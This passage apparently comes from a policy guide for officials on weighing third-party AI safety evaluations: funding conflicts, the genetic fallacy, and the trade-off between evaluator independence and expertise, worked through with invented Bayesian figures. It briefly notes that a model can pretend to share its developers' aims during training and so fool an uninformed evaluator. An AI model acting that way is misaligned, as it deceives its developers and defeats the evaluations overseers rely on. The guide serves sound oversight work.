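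An official should also ask who would run the clearinghouse. The Federation of American Scientists hosts other people's projects through fiscal sponsorship, so an official could reasonably ask whether it hopes to host this one. If it does, that would be a reason to invite competing bids, though it wouldn't make the idea bad.

A brief from another group can help show what a report is missing. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Better-funded auditors wouldn't have solved that problem, because the law required them to check too little. The official should therefore settle what evaluators have to examine before deciding who accredits them.

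### Is it a fallacy to judge a source by its funding?

Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. An argument's funding doesn't determine whether it is sound, and a reader who can check every step can judge the argument without considering who paid for it. For example, if an industry group says that a bill contradicts an existing law, an official can compare the two texts.

But readers have to take much of an evaluation on trust. When an evaluator says that confidential evidence supports its conclusion, they can't check that evidence and have to decide how far to trust the evaluator. It is reasonable to ask who funds it, just as a court may ask whether the defendant is paying a witness. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. An evaluator's funding should matter less when it publishes more of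 its evidence.

Knowing who funded a test also helps an official decide what to check. The drug trials suggest that if a developer paid for the test, the official should examine the choice of tasks more closely than the arithmetic.

Distrusting a source doesn't justify believing the opposite, so it is a fallacy to conclude that a model must be dangerous because a firm with a conflict of interest cleared it. Suppose an evaluator passes every model, safe or unsafe. An official who thought a model was 50% likely to be safe before the evaluation should still think so after it passes.

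People also tend to ask about funding only when they dislike a conclusion. A ministry could guard against this by having one person answer the eight questions before reading the findings, and another read the findings without knowing who funded the report.

### What if the most independent body knows the least?

Officials can't solve this problem by always choosing the evaluator with the fewest ties. Suppose an outsider with no conflicts has so little access that it misses most flaws, passing 97% of safe models and 75% of unsafe ones (these figures are also invented). If a model starts with a 50% chance of being safe, a pass from the outsider raises that chance only to 56%, slightly less than a pass from the lenient evaluator would.

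Most people who set criteria for evaluators want both independence and expertise. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the European AI Office held on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. Anthropic also asks for both, and counts knowing how tests can go wrong as part of expertise. For example, a model can pretend to share its developers' aims while they are training it. A completely independent evaluator who had never heard of this could still be fooled.

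When nobody available has both qualities, an official can have people with close ties to a developer explain the evidence and people without such ties decide what it proves. The second group needs enough time and knowledge to notice when an explanation doesn't make sense, but it doesn't need to be able to build an AI model. CDT notes that even an inquiry with very little independence can produce useful findings if it is specific enough.

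How much an official should worry about the trade-off also depends on the result. To trust a clean report, the official needs an evaluator that could have found a problem and would have reported it. The official needs less assurance about an evaluator that reports a serious flaw, because it has already found and reported one. The outsider above fails 3% of safe models and 25% of unsafe ones, so about 89% of the models it fails are unsafe, the same as for the strict evaluator.

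That figure depends on the outsider rarely raising false alarms, and poor access can cause false alarms too. An outsider might report that a model will explain how to make a toxin, not knowing that a separate filter blocks the answer before users see it. If the outsider failed 15% of safe models, only about 63% of its failing verdicts would be correct. The official should therefore give the developer a short deadline to respond with evidence, and have someone independent check that the filter exists and works.
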